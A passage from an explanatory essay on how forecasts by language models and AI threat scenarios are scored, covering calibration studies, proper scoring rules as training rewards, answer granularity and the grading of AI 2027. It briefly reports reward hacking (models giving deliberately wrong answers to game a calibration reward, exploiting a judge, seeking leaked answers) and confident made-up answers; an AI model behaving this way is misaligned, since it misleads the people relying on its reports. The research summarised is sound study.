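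Something similar may have happened in Prophet Arena. Yang and colleagues measured the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. On the full set of events, it was 0.042 for GPT-5 and 0.069 for the market, so GPT-5 may have been right to be more cautious than the market.

Caution is also appropriate when a model has little information, because a forecaster who knows almost nothing about a question should stay close to the overall frequency of "yes" answers. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models the text of questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, without any news or prices. On recent questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall share of "yes" answers would have scored about 0.216. The paper describes the Claude models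 as converging on "the same hedged predictions", but its evidence is that they tended to make large errors on the same questions. This shows that the models agreed with each other, not that they were too cautious.

### Evidence of overconfidence

Nel (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, using KalshiBench, a set of 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025. All five models appeared overconfident, with calibration errors from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Always forecasting 40%, the overall share of "yes" answers, would have given a Brier score of 0.24, and only Claude did better, at 0.227.

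However, the answer format probably explains much of the measured error. Nel's prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" and then for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave "yes" a probability below 50% only once. It seems to have reported its confidence in its own answer, so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". Three other models show the same mismatch to a lesser degree:

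| Model | "No" answers | Probabilities of "yes" below 50% | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 81.7% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 80.1% | 65.3% |

Average confidence is the average probability given to the likelier answer, so forecasts of 10% and 90% both count as 90% confidence. The mix-up has little effect on this average, which still exceeds the share of correct answers by about 5 to 16 percentage points. If GPT-5.2's numbers are confidence in its own answers, its Brier score falls from 0.43 to roughly 0.25, according to a calculation from Nel's grouped figures. The remaining overconfidence is serious, since GPT-5.2 was wrong on 28% of the answers it gave with more than 90% confidence, and Claude on 21%.

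Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found that a different prompt can reverse the error. Lu gave twelve models 464 Metaculus questions and summaries of news articles. When the prompt asked directly for a forecast, the models were typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. Qwen3-32B, for example, was almost certain of events that happened only half the time.

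A second prompt asked for a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event on the day the answer became known. With this prompt, two Claude Sonnet models assigned probabilities of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. o3 also became less accurate on the main set of 334 questions, with its Brier score worsening from 0.135 to 0.199. The models and news articles were the same for both prompts, so the extra caution came from how Lu asked the question.

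### What could reconcile the findings?

Random variation between runs may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose an event has a true probability of 50%, and each run of a model gives 30% or 70% at random. Each run looks overconfident, but the average of many runs is correct. If the runs have also found different pieces of evidence, their average can be too cautious, as in the example with two clues. This explanation fits the overconfidence in KalshiBench, which used individual answers, and the caution in Bridgewater's test, which combined ten forecasts for each question. It fits Lu's results less well, because Lu averaged five answers to each question and still found overconfidence.

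Prompts and information matter too. Models in Prophet Arena could see market prices, those in KalshiBench had only the question and its rules, and the AIA Forecaster could run its own searches. The studies also used different models and questions, so comparing them cannot isolate any one cause. Still, their results make it unlikely that language models in general are too cautious.

### The score penalizes excessive caution

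In Alur and colleagues' example, the true probability is 85% and a model forecasts 60%. The hedge raises the expected Brier score by about half, from 0.1275 to 0.19. Bridgewater's correction would move the forecast to 67% and lower the expected score to 0.16.

Bridgewater's researchers calculated the Brier score after o3 had made its forecasts and did not train the model on the results, so that score cannot have caused its caution. If a score did contribute, it was one used in o3's training.

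Alur and colleagues suspect that hedging comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. If raters prefer careful answers, a model could learn to avoid strong claims. Nel suspects that the same training causes overconfidence, because raters may prefer answers that sound sure. Either could be true of some models, but neither study tested its explanation. Researchers could test both explanations by comparing the same model's forecasts before and after this training, using the same questions and prompt.

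If human ratings cause the hedging, the models are in a sense hedging because of how people scored them. But those scores would measure what raters like, so the remedy would be to change the training rather than abandon the Brier score for forecasts.

The Brier score, however, barely penalizes small hedges. If 98% was the right probability that Cielo would keep the record, saying 97% added only 0.0001 to the expected score. Yet the change raises the stated chance of a new record from 2% to 3%, which could matter to someone betting on it. Other proper scores penalize errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, so the choice of score could matter when a model is trained on it.

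### Training one model on five proper scores

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested this by training OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B separately with each of five scores as the reward. All five are strictly proper, so in theory they all encourage the same honest forecasts. The researchers kept the starting model, the questions, the number of training steps and the other settings the same.

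The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, a forecast of 2% receives nearly four times the penalty of a 50% forecast under the Brier score, but between five and six times under the logarithmic score. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²].

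The other two, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), weight errors more heavily in some ranges of probability than in others. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 50%. The Beta(8,8) formula gives probabilities near 50% about 100,000 times as much weight as those near 95%. It is still strictly proper, but a forecaster who believes 95% can expect almost the same score from saying 90%.

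The data were 8,041 yes/no questions based on news from July 2024 to January 2026, 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. For each question, the model saw only news from before a cutoff date. During training, it gave eight answers to each question, and the method made answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

On a single question, bolder forecasts on the correct side therefore always score better. If the event happens and three of the answers are 30%, 50% and 70%, the last has the best Brier score, even if the true probability was 50%. Honest probabilities score best only over many similar questions, when some turn out to be "yes" and others "no". Training lasted 200 steps with a batch size of 32, which would cover at most 6,400 questions, less than one pass through the training set. After so little training, five rewards with the same ideal forecast could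 easily lead to different results.

In the test question results below, lower Brier scores and calibration errors are better, as are logarithmic scores closer to zero. AUC measures ranking ability, and is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not.

| Reward used in training | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | Ranking ability (AUC) |
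|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Training with any of the five scores significantly improved the Brier score. It also made low probabilities much more common, which was appropriate because the answer to only 28.5% of the test questions was "yes". The original model may have been pulled toward 50%, or it may have expected too many events to happen. In either case, training on proper scores reduced its calibration error, which is the opposite of what we would expect if such scores taught models to hedge.

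The reduction was smallest with Beta(8,8), perhaps because this reward does little to correct probabilities near 0% and 100%. The average answer length also ranged from 363 tokens (word fragments) with the spherical reward to 2,692 with Beta(8,8), so the training runs used different amounts of computing.

Turtel and colleagues then used a statistical model to divide the improvement in the Brier score into three parts. *Bias* is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. *Information* is the variation in forecasts that tracks outcomes, and *noise* is the remaining variation. The table gives each part's estimated contribution as a percentage of the original model's Brier score. Positive numbers are improvements.

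| Reward used in training | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 |

The models trained on the logarithmic and Brier scores were almost equally accurate, but the logarithmic-score model gained more from reduced noise and the Brier-score model gained more from added information. With Beta(8,8), an increase in noise offset part of the improvement.

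The main comparison used only one training run per reward, so chance could account for some of the differences. The researchers repeated the training three times with the logarithmic and Brier rewards. The average Brier scores were 0.1651 for the logarithmic reward and 0.1662 for the Brier reward, reversing their order from the main comparison. The three runs with the Brier reward ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the gap between the best four rewards in the main comparison, so the small differences in accuracy are no basis for choosing a reward. The contrast between information and noise persisted in the repeated runs, and the logarithmic reward still gave better calibration on average.

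Three of the five researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced the questions. The study also covers only one model and one set of questions, so other researchers would need to repeat it with different models and questions.

If the contrast holds up, which reward is better may depend on how people use the forecasts. Less noise helps when someone acts on a single forecast, but averaging several can remove some of the noise from a better-informed model. In the main comparison, taking the median of five answers improved the Brier score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 for the model trained on the Brier score, and from 0.1653 to 0.1627 for the one trained on the logarithmic score.

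## What happens when a model has to name a specific answer?

A yes/no question about whether Yulia Svyrydenko will become prime minister of Ukraine supplies the name, which is the hardest part of the forecast. With a free-form question, such as "Who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine?", the model has to generate the candidates itself. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained language models on about 50,000 free-form questions in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They chose this format partly because a model can get half of all yes/no questions right through bad reasoning, which makes the training rewards noisy, and partly because the most valuable forecasts often concern outcomes that nobody thought to list.

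The model gives a short answer and the probability that it is right. A second language model, the judge, compares the answer with the known outcome and accepts harmless variations, such as "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" for "Geoffrey Hinton". Chandak and colleagues used different judges for training and evaluation, in case the model had learned to exploit the training judge's mistakes. The two judges agreed on about 97% of answers, and the researchers agreed with the judges' grades more than 95% of the time. Using AI to look up the outcome also introduces errors. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that their AI agents resolve yes/no questions correctly about 95% of the time.

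The judge gives no credit for near misses. One question asked when New York City would certify the results of its 2025 Democratic mayoral primary. The trained model answered August 15, with a probability of 20%. The correct date was July 15, but an answer ten years off would have received the same score.

### What a long shot earns

Chandak and colleagues adapt the multi-category Brier score, treating every possible answer as a category. They assume the model gives zero probability to every answer it does not name. A model that is certain of a wrong name therefore gets the double penalty, a total of 2, while one that names nobody gets a penalty of 1.

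Subtracting the penalty from 1 turns it into a reward. If the model gives its answer a probability *q*, it earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² when the answer is right and −*q*² when it is wrong. Suppose the answer's true chance of being right is *p*. The expected reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*p* − *q*)²

The average score is highest at *q* = *p*, so the model does best by reporting its chances honestly, for an average of *p*². A guess with a 10% chance of being right, reported as 10%, earns 0.19 if it is right and loses 0.01 if it is wrong. That averages 0.01, slightly more than the 0 the model would get for answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero.

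Chandak and colleagues therefore tried adding one point for every correct answer. The extra point does not depend on *q*, so a model still does best by reporting its true confidence, but the 10% guess now earns 0.11 on average. The table gives the expected reward for an honestly reported guess. "Unknown" earns 0 in every column.

| Chance of being right | Accuracy only | Brier only | Accuracy + Brier |
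|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.44 |

The reward for a long shot is so small partly because the model can name only one answer. If ten candidates were equally likely and the model could list them all at 10% each, it would get 0.10 instead of 0.01 under the same Brier score. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also give some probability to other answers, and leave lists of guesses to future work.

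Overconfidence can eliminate even the small advantage of guessing. Because the expected reward is 2*pq* − *q*², a guess beats "Unknown" only if the stated probability *q* is less than twice the true probability *p*. A model that assigns 30% to guesses that are right 10% of the time loses 0.03 on average. With the extra point for accuracy, it would gain 0.07.

### Three rewards compared

Chandak and colleagues built their training set, OpenForesight, from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025 by Forbes, CNN and three other outlets. One language model wrote up to three questions for each article, about 745,000 in all. Another rejected 60% of them, usually because the article did not clearly settle the answer, and chose the best remaining question from each article. More than 40% of the chosen questions contained the answer in their own text, so the model rewrote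 them or the researchers dropped them. Removing questions with numerical answers and questions about events before 2024 left 52,183. The answer is a person's name in about 45% of these and a place in 20%.

A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for leaked answers. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

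The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. As in Turtel and colleagues' experiment, the model gave eight answers to each question during training and learned from those with above-average rewards. It could read up to five news excerpts, published at least a month before the question's resolution date. Chandak and colleagues tested the three rewards on 207 questions drawn from the Guardian's coverage of July 2025.

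Rewarding accuracy alone damaged calibration, which is unsurprising because that reward doesn't depend on the stated probability. The model's Brier-based score fell below zero, so it would have scored better by answering "Unknown" every time.

With the Brier reward alone, calibration was much better but accuracy improved less. The model answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of samples. With the combined reward, that share fell to about 4%. The combined reward also gave the highest accuracy of the three and the same Brier-based score as the Brier reward alone.

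The formula explains how accuracy can rise while the Brier-based score stays the same. If guesses with a 10% chance of being right replace "Unknown" in 36% of samples, accuracy rises by 3.6 percentage points but the Brier-based score by only 0.0036. With 207 questions, chance could account for a difference of a few points in accuracy, but hardly for the drop in "Unknown" answers from 40% to 4%.

Training also taught the model to lower its confidence when it had little information. One question asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by the end of July 2025. The untrained model answered South Korea with a probability of 85%. Partway through training, it gave the same answer a probability of 60%, and later it answered China with a probability of 30%. The correct answer was India, so all three answers were wrong, but the loss fell from 0.72 to 0.36 and then to 0.09.

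The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, was trained on free-form questions with the combined reward and on 2,000 yes/no questions. It answered 33% of 302 new questions correctly and had a better Brier-based score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. In a separate test, training on 20,000 yes/no questions raised the free-form score from −0.009 to only 0.004, while training on 20,000 free-form questions raised it to 0.086.

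### How close is this to the double penalty?

The surge in "Unknown" answers is the closest known parallel in language models to the double penalty. A weather network trained on squared error learns to weaken storms whose position it cannot predict, and Qwen3-8B learned to leave out uncertain names. In both cases, a specific attempt that fails scores worse than no attempt, and training on the score made the forecasts less specific.

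The causes differ, however. For a single map, a blurred forecast gives the best expected squared error, so the weather network was optimizing its score correctly. The free-form Brier reward is proper, and a well-calibrated model's expected reward is always higher for an honest guess than for "Unknown", so the problem there is a weak learning signal.

The training method shows why the signal is weak. Suppose a model gives eight independent guesses to a hard question, each with a 10% chance of being right. All eight will be wrong 43% of the time. Each then earns −0.01, and an "Unknown" among them would have scored best. When one guess is right, it earns 0.20 more than the others under the Brier reward, but 1.20 more under the combined reward. The usual version of this training method divides the differences by the spread of rewards within the group, which magnifies small differences. Chandak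 and colleagues left this step out to keep training stable, which may have weakened the signal further.

Some other rewards encourage a model to give up. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, set out conditions under which a reward encourages both honesty and effort. One is that the expected reward for an honest answer must rise with *p*, the answer's chance of being right. The free-form Brier reward meets this condition because its expected value is *p*², which rises with *p*.

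The ordinary yes/no Brier score, applied to the question "Is my answer right?", can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest one. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of zero earns 0. Giving too much weight to calibration has a similar effect. If a correct answer earns one point and the Brier penalty counts double, any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right has a lower expected reward than a deliberate error. Tan and colleagues call this behavior "confidence reward hacking" and report that it can occur on practical datasets.

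Their condition guarantees that effort raises the expected reward, but the increase may be too small for a model to learn from. Under the free-form Brier reward, improving a guess from a 1% to a 10% chance of being correct adds less than 0.01 to the expected reward.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most language-model tests have the opposite fault because they reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models make up facts partly because tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

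Accuracy-only grading also rewards false precision. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" where "Sometime in autumn" would be honest. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. If only an exact date counts as correct, a date with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than the season.

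Readers can't reliably tell from a model's wording which answers are guesses. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of models' wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for the others.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The deduction is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds *t*.

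Chandak's Brier reward is closely related to this proposal. A theorem of Tan and colleagues implies that the reward equals a weighted average over tests with every possible threshold, with weight 2(1 − *t*) on the test with threshold *t*. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns something only in the tests with thresholds below 10%, which is another way to see why it earns so little. The extra point for accuracy amounts to adding a test with a threshold of zero, where guessing is always worthwhile.

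### How precise should the answer be?

A free-form question can have several true answers at different levels of detail. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to an event happening on a particular date and 80% to it happening that year. If the judge accepted either answer, the expected Brier reward would be 0.09 for the date and 0.64 for the year. With an added point for accuracy, the year would still score higher, at 1.44 to 0.39. The reward is proper for the probability attached to an answer, but here, unlike with "Unknown", the score itself favors the vaguer answer.

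Chandak and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the level of detail in advance. Under their instructions, each question must specify the format of its answer, for example whether a date needs a day or only a year. The model then gains nothing from a vaguer answer, but it also gets no credit for a correct year when the question requires the day.

In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) reward both truth and detail. Their data set, GRANOLA-EQ, contains about 12,000 factual questions with an average of nearly three correct answers each, ordered from most to least specific. For the question of who wrote the play *The Adding Machine*, the correct answers are "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright". An answer is accurate if it matches any level. Its informativeness is e^(−λ(*i* − 1)) if it matches level *i*, and 0 if it matches none. The most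 specific answer earns 1, and λ determines how quickly the credit falls as answers become less specific.

The choice of λ also determines which answer a model should give. If the year is one level below the date in the earlier example, the year is the better answer when λ is below 0.98, and the date is better when λ is above 0.98. The method provides no way to determine the right value of λ, just as the FSS provides no way to determine how wide the window should be.

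Yona and colleagues also tested a way to make a model's answers only as specific as its knowledge allows. The model answers several times, and a second step keeps only what the answers have in common. ChatGPT gave three different birthdays for the economist Mark Bils, all in 1958. The combined answer would be "1958", which is correct. With the language model PaLM 2-M, the method cut errors from 50% to 35–37%. Prompts that allowed "I don't know" cut errors about as much, but led the model to decline up to 20% of questions, compared with 7%.

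A model can get a vague answer right without knowing much. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could guess "Russia" as someone's birthplace from a Russian-sounding name. Levels of detail are also hard to define outside dates and places. *Granuscore* (2026) notes that the level of detail of the answer "England" depends on the question.

For dates, Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, replace λ with a measure of how far an answer narrows down the possibilities. They treat a range of 1,000 years as no information, so a correct answer that covers *w* years earns

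log(1000/*w*) / log(1000 × 365)

A correct answer earns 1 point if it names a day, 0.54 for a year, 0.36 for a decade and 0.18 for a century. "I don't know" earns 0, and any wrong answer loses a full point, even one with the right year but the wrong day.

The scores treat the earlier example very differently:

| Score | Date (30% chance) | Year (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, exact date required | 0.30 | 0 |
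| Accuracy, either accepted | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Free-form Brier, either accepted | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Informativeness, λ = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Informativeness, λ = 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Ellinger and Groh | −0.40 | 0.23 |

Ellinger and Groh tested four models on the birth and death dates of well-known people. Reducing every date given by Ministral 3 3B to just the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%. For the smallest model, LFM2.5-1.2B, reducing dates to the century raised accuracy from 14% to 87%. Accuracy alone would make these vaguer answers look very successful, but they averaged only 0.03 on Ellinger and Groh's measure.

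The researchers then trained each model to choose its own level of detail. For each question, they sampled 20 answers and trained the model to give the most precise value that at least 16 of them agreed on. Ministral's accuracy was 70%, lower than with years alone, but its average score was 0.30 instead of 0.15. The largest model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.30 when the researchers shortened its dates to years, but only 0.16 after this training. A model may repeat the same mistake across its answers, so agreement among them doesn't mean they are correct.

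### Partial credit for forecasts

Those tests cover known facts. FutureX, a live benchmark for AI forecasting agents, gives partial credit for predictions. For a number, such as a share price, the score is 1 − (error/σ)², with a minimum of 0, where σ is the standard deviation of the quantity over the previous seven days. An error of half a standard deviation scores 0.75, and an error of one standard deviation or more scores 0. For a ranked list, an agent earns the full point only for the exact order. Otherwise, it earns 0.8 times the share of correct items, so the right five films in the wrong order score 0.8.

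The cutoff at one standard deviation removes the incentive to blur when the possible outcomes are far apart, but not when they are close together. Suppose σ is 5 and a price is equally likely to end at 98 or 102. Forecasting 100 scores 0.84, while forecasting 98 scores 0.68 on average, so the middle value is best, as it is under squared error. If the two equally likely prices are instead 90 and 110, forecasting 100 always scores zero, while forecasting either 90 or 110 scores 0.50 on average.

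Partial credit can also reward an agent for naming every possibility. *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment for forecasting agents, scores multiple-choice answers by F1, which combines the share of selected options that are correct with the share of correct options that are selected. On a question with two options, selecting both would score 0.67, while picking one at random would average 0.50, so FutureWorld gives zero to any agent that selects both.

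FutureX asks for a number or a list without a probability, so an agent that is sure of its answer gets the same score as one that guesses the same answer. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) entered three of FutureX's weekly rounds in September 2026, but left the open-ended questions out of the main comparison because the study was about probability forecasts.

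## How should a detailed threat scenario be scored?

A threat scenario joins many specific predictions into one story, so its writers have to decide how precise to make each one. Suppose a scenario contains ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right. On average eight will be right, but all ten will be right only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A vaguer scenario that makes three broad, independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, will be entirely right 86% of the time (0.95³).

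Grading a scenario as a whole as true or false therefore strongly favors vagueness. Grading each item separately narrows the gap, since the detailed scenario then averages 80% and the vague one 95%. The vague scenario still scores higher because safe claims are easier to get right.

A grader can remove that advantage by comparing each scenario with what other informed people expected. Reporting the true probability *p* beats reporting *q* by an average of (*p* − *q*)² on the Brier score. If skeptics would have given each of the ten details a 20% chance, the detailed scenario gains 0.36 per item, or 3.6 in total. If they would have given the three broad claims 90%, the vague account gains less than 0.01 in total. But this comparison needs a probability for every detail, which a story told as a single sequence of events doesn't include.

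The details of a real scenario are rarely independent. Suppose a scenario has ten details, and there is an 84% chance that AI progresses fast enough for the story to work. If it does, each detail has a 95% chance of happening. If it doesn't, none of them happens. Each detail still has about an 80% chance overall, but all ten are right 50% of the time and all ten are wrong 16% of the time. If the details were independent, all ten would be wrong about once in ten million cases. A coherent story is therefore more likely to be completely right than multiplying the chances of its details suggests, and far more likely to be completely wrong.

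### Why detail persuades

Readers tend to make the opposite mistake, because detail can make a story feel more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

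This error is called the conjunction fallacy. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* rules out the possibility that people took the shorter statement to mean "suspension but no invasion", because each group saw only one statement. It then invites readers to count the details that their favorite futurist adds to a prediction.

The invasion probably raised the estimates because it supplied a plausible cause. The experiment shows that the two groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not which group was further from the truth. People who saw only the shorter statement may have overlooked a real way that a break in relations could happen. Similarly, a reader who becomes more worried about AI after reading a scenario may be reasoning well, as long as they still consider the general danger more likely than that particular story. The fallacy becomes much less common when people think in frequencies, for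 example by asking how many of 1,000 possible futures would include the event.

### One delay, many misses

Scenarios that give dates have their own form of the double penalty. Suppose a scenario names one milestone for each month of a year, and every milestone arrives one month late. If a grader asks whether each one arrived by its date, the scenario gets 0 out of 12, because the grader counts the same one-month error twelve times. A skeptic who said that none of the milestones would ever happen gets 12 out of 12, despite being wrong about all of them.

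Asking about exact months is no better, because the scenario makes 24 errors and the skeptic makes 12. The ranking reverses if the grader asks whether each milestone has been reached by the end of each of 13 months. The scenario is then wrong on 12 of the 156 questions and the skeptic on 78.

Another solution is to estimate a single delay for the whole scenario, then score how well the scenario matches events after adjusting for that delay. This resembles the way Hoffman and others separated displacement from the other errors in a weather map. The best-known AI scenario has been graded in roughly this way by its own writers.

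### How the writers of AI 2027 graded it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The story has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it races ahead. Kokotajlo and colleagues made it "as concrete and quantitative as possible", even though that meant depicting only one of many possible futures.

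AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) gives each numerical prediction for 2025 a *pace of progress*, which is 1 if reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. Overall, reality moved about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

This is a measure of displacement in time, and the delay grows with the length of the forecast:

| Event due after | Arrives at 65% pace | At 75% | At 90% |
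|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9.2 months | 8.0 months | 6.7 months |
| 12 months | 18.5 months | 16.0 months | 13.3 months |
| 24 months | 36.9 months | 32.0 months | 26.7 months |

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid takeoff it places in 2027 would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they chose a later range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

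The average conceals large differences between items:

| Item | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The headline figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Averaging over all the predictions gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, while averaging over categories gives 58 to 66%. The graders preferred the category figures, which are lower, because they considered computing power less central than other measures of progress. Averaging over categories also avoids counting one success seven times, which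 would be as misleading as counting one delay twelve times.

They also had to decide which version of a prediction to grade. The evaluation group METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as the writers' model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as shown in the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

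The grade for *uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up AI software research, was especially low. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had changed their minds about its starting level. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI makes research 20% faster today and predicts 40% by the end of the year. If the true figures are 0% and 20%, uplift has risen as much as predicted but has only reached the level where the forecaster thought it began. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project suggested that the scenario's uplift grade was "arguably" too harsh.

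The graders found most of the qualitative predictions on pace. For example, AI agents appeared in mid-2025 as personal assistants but struggled to win many users. The graders acknowledged that some other statements were easy to get right because they were already true at publication.

One verdict remained open. The scenario predicted that AI systems in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The chatbot Grok then praised Hitler in the "MechaHitler" episode, which the graders called a potential counterexample. However, a footnote to the scenario had excluded behavior that users encouraged, and users had prompted some of Grok's behavior but not all of it.

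### What outside graders found

An early outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), concluded that progress was about one month behind the scenario, and that by the end of September 2025 reality had essentially matched every prediction for August. The scenario was only about five months old in August, so a one-month delay implies progress at roughly 80% of the predicted pace. The review was too generous on coding. According to the AI Futures Project, the best SWE-bench score at the end of 2025 was 81%, below the 85% the scenario predicted by mid-year.

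An independent tracker follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. About a year after publication, it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Its summary counts 27 of the 53, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track. Without the 22 predictions that had no clear verdict, the figure is 27 of 31, or 87%. Neither figure measures accuracy in the usual sense, because calling a prediction "on track" is itself a forecast.

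The tracker's maintainer found that predictions about capabilities tended to run late, while those about security and government tended to come early. *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports similar parallels. It was published by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped produce the forecasts behind AI 2027 and was the most conservative contributor. The update's reviewer remarks that a story is hard to grade because nobody can measure how many details were right or how close they came. The review instead sets passages from the scenario beside recent events.

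Whether one of those events counts as early or late depends on which passage of the scenario it is matched to. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed this ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning, and gave only about 40 organizations access to the model. FutureSearch matches the hacking ability to a line in the scenario's section on late 2025, and the restricted release to a line in the section on January 2027. The tracker matches the hacking ability to a more advanced system in early 2027. The ability therefore arrived a few months late by FutureSearch's match and most of a year early by the tracker's.

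A looser parallel involves the scenario's prediction that "AI safety sympathizers" will lose their positions inside the leading company in 2027. In February 2026 the US defense secretary designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a federal judge later blocked the designation. FutureSearch sees the same political logic in both. A grader who doesn't set a limit in advance on how far an event may differ from the prediction can keep loosening the criteria until something similar counts as a match.

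FutureSearch did update its forecast, but not by much. It moved its median date for superhuman AI coders from 2032 to 2031.

### When reality caught up

By then the AI Futures Project was also revising its estimates. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that progress in coding had been faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

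In a second grading in August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and used 75% as their working figure. They also dropped some old items, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, so the poor SWE-bench result no longer counted. The increase from 65% therefore doesn't measure acceleration alone.

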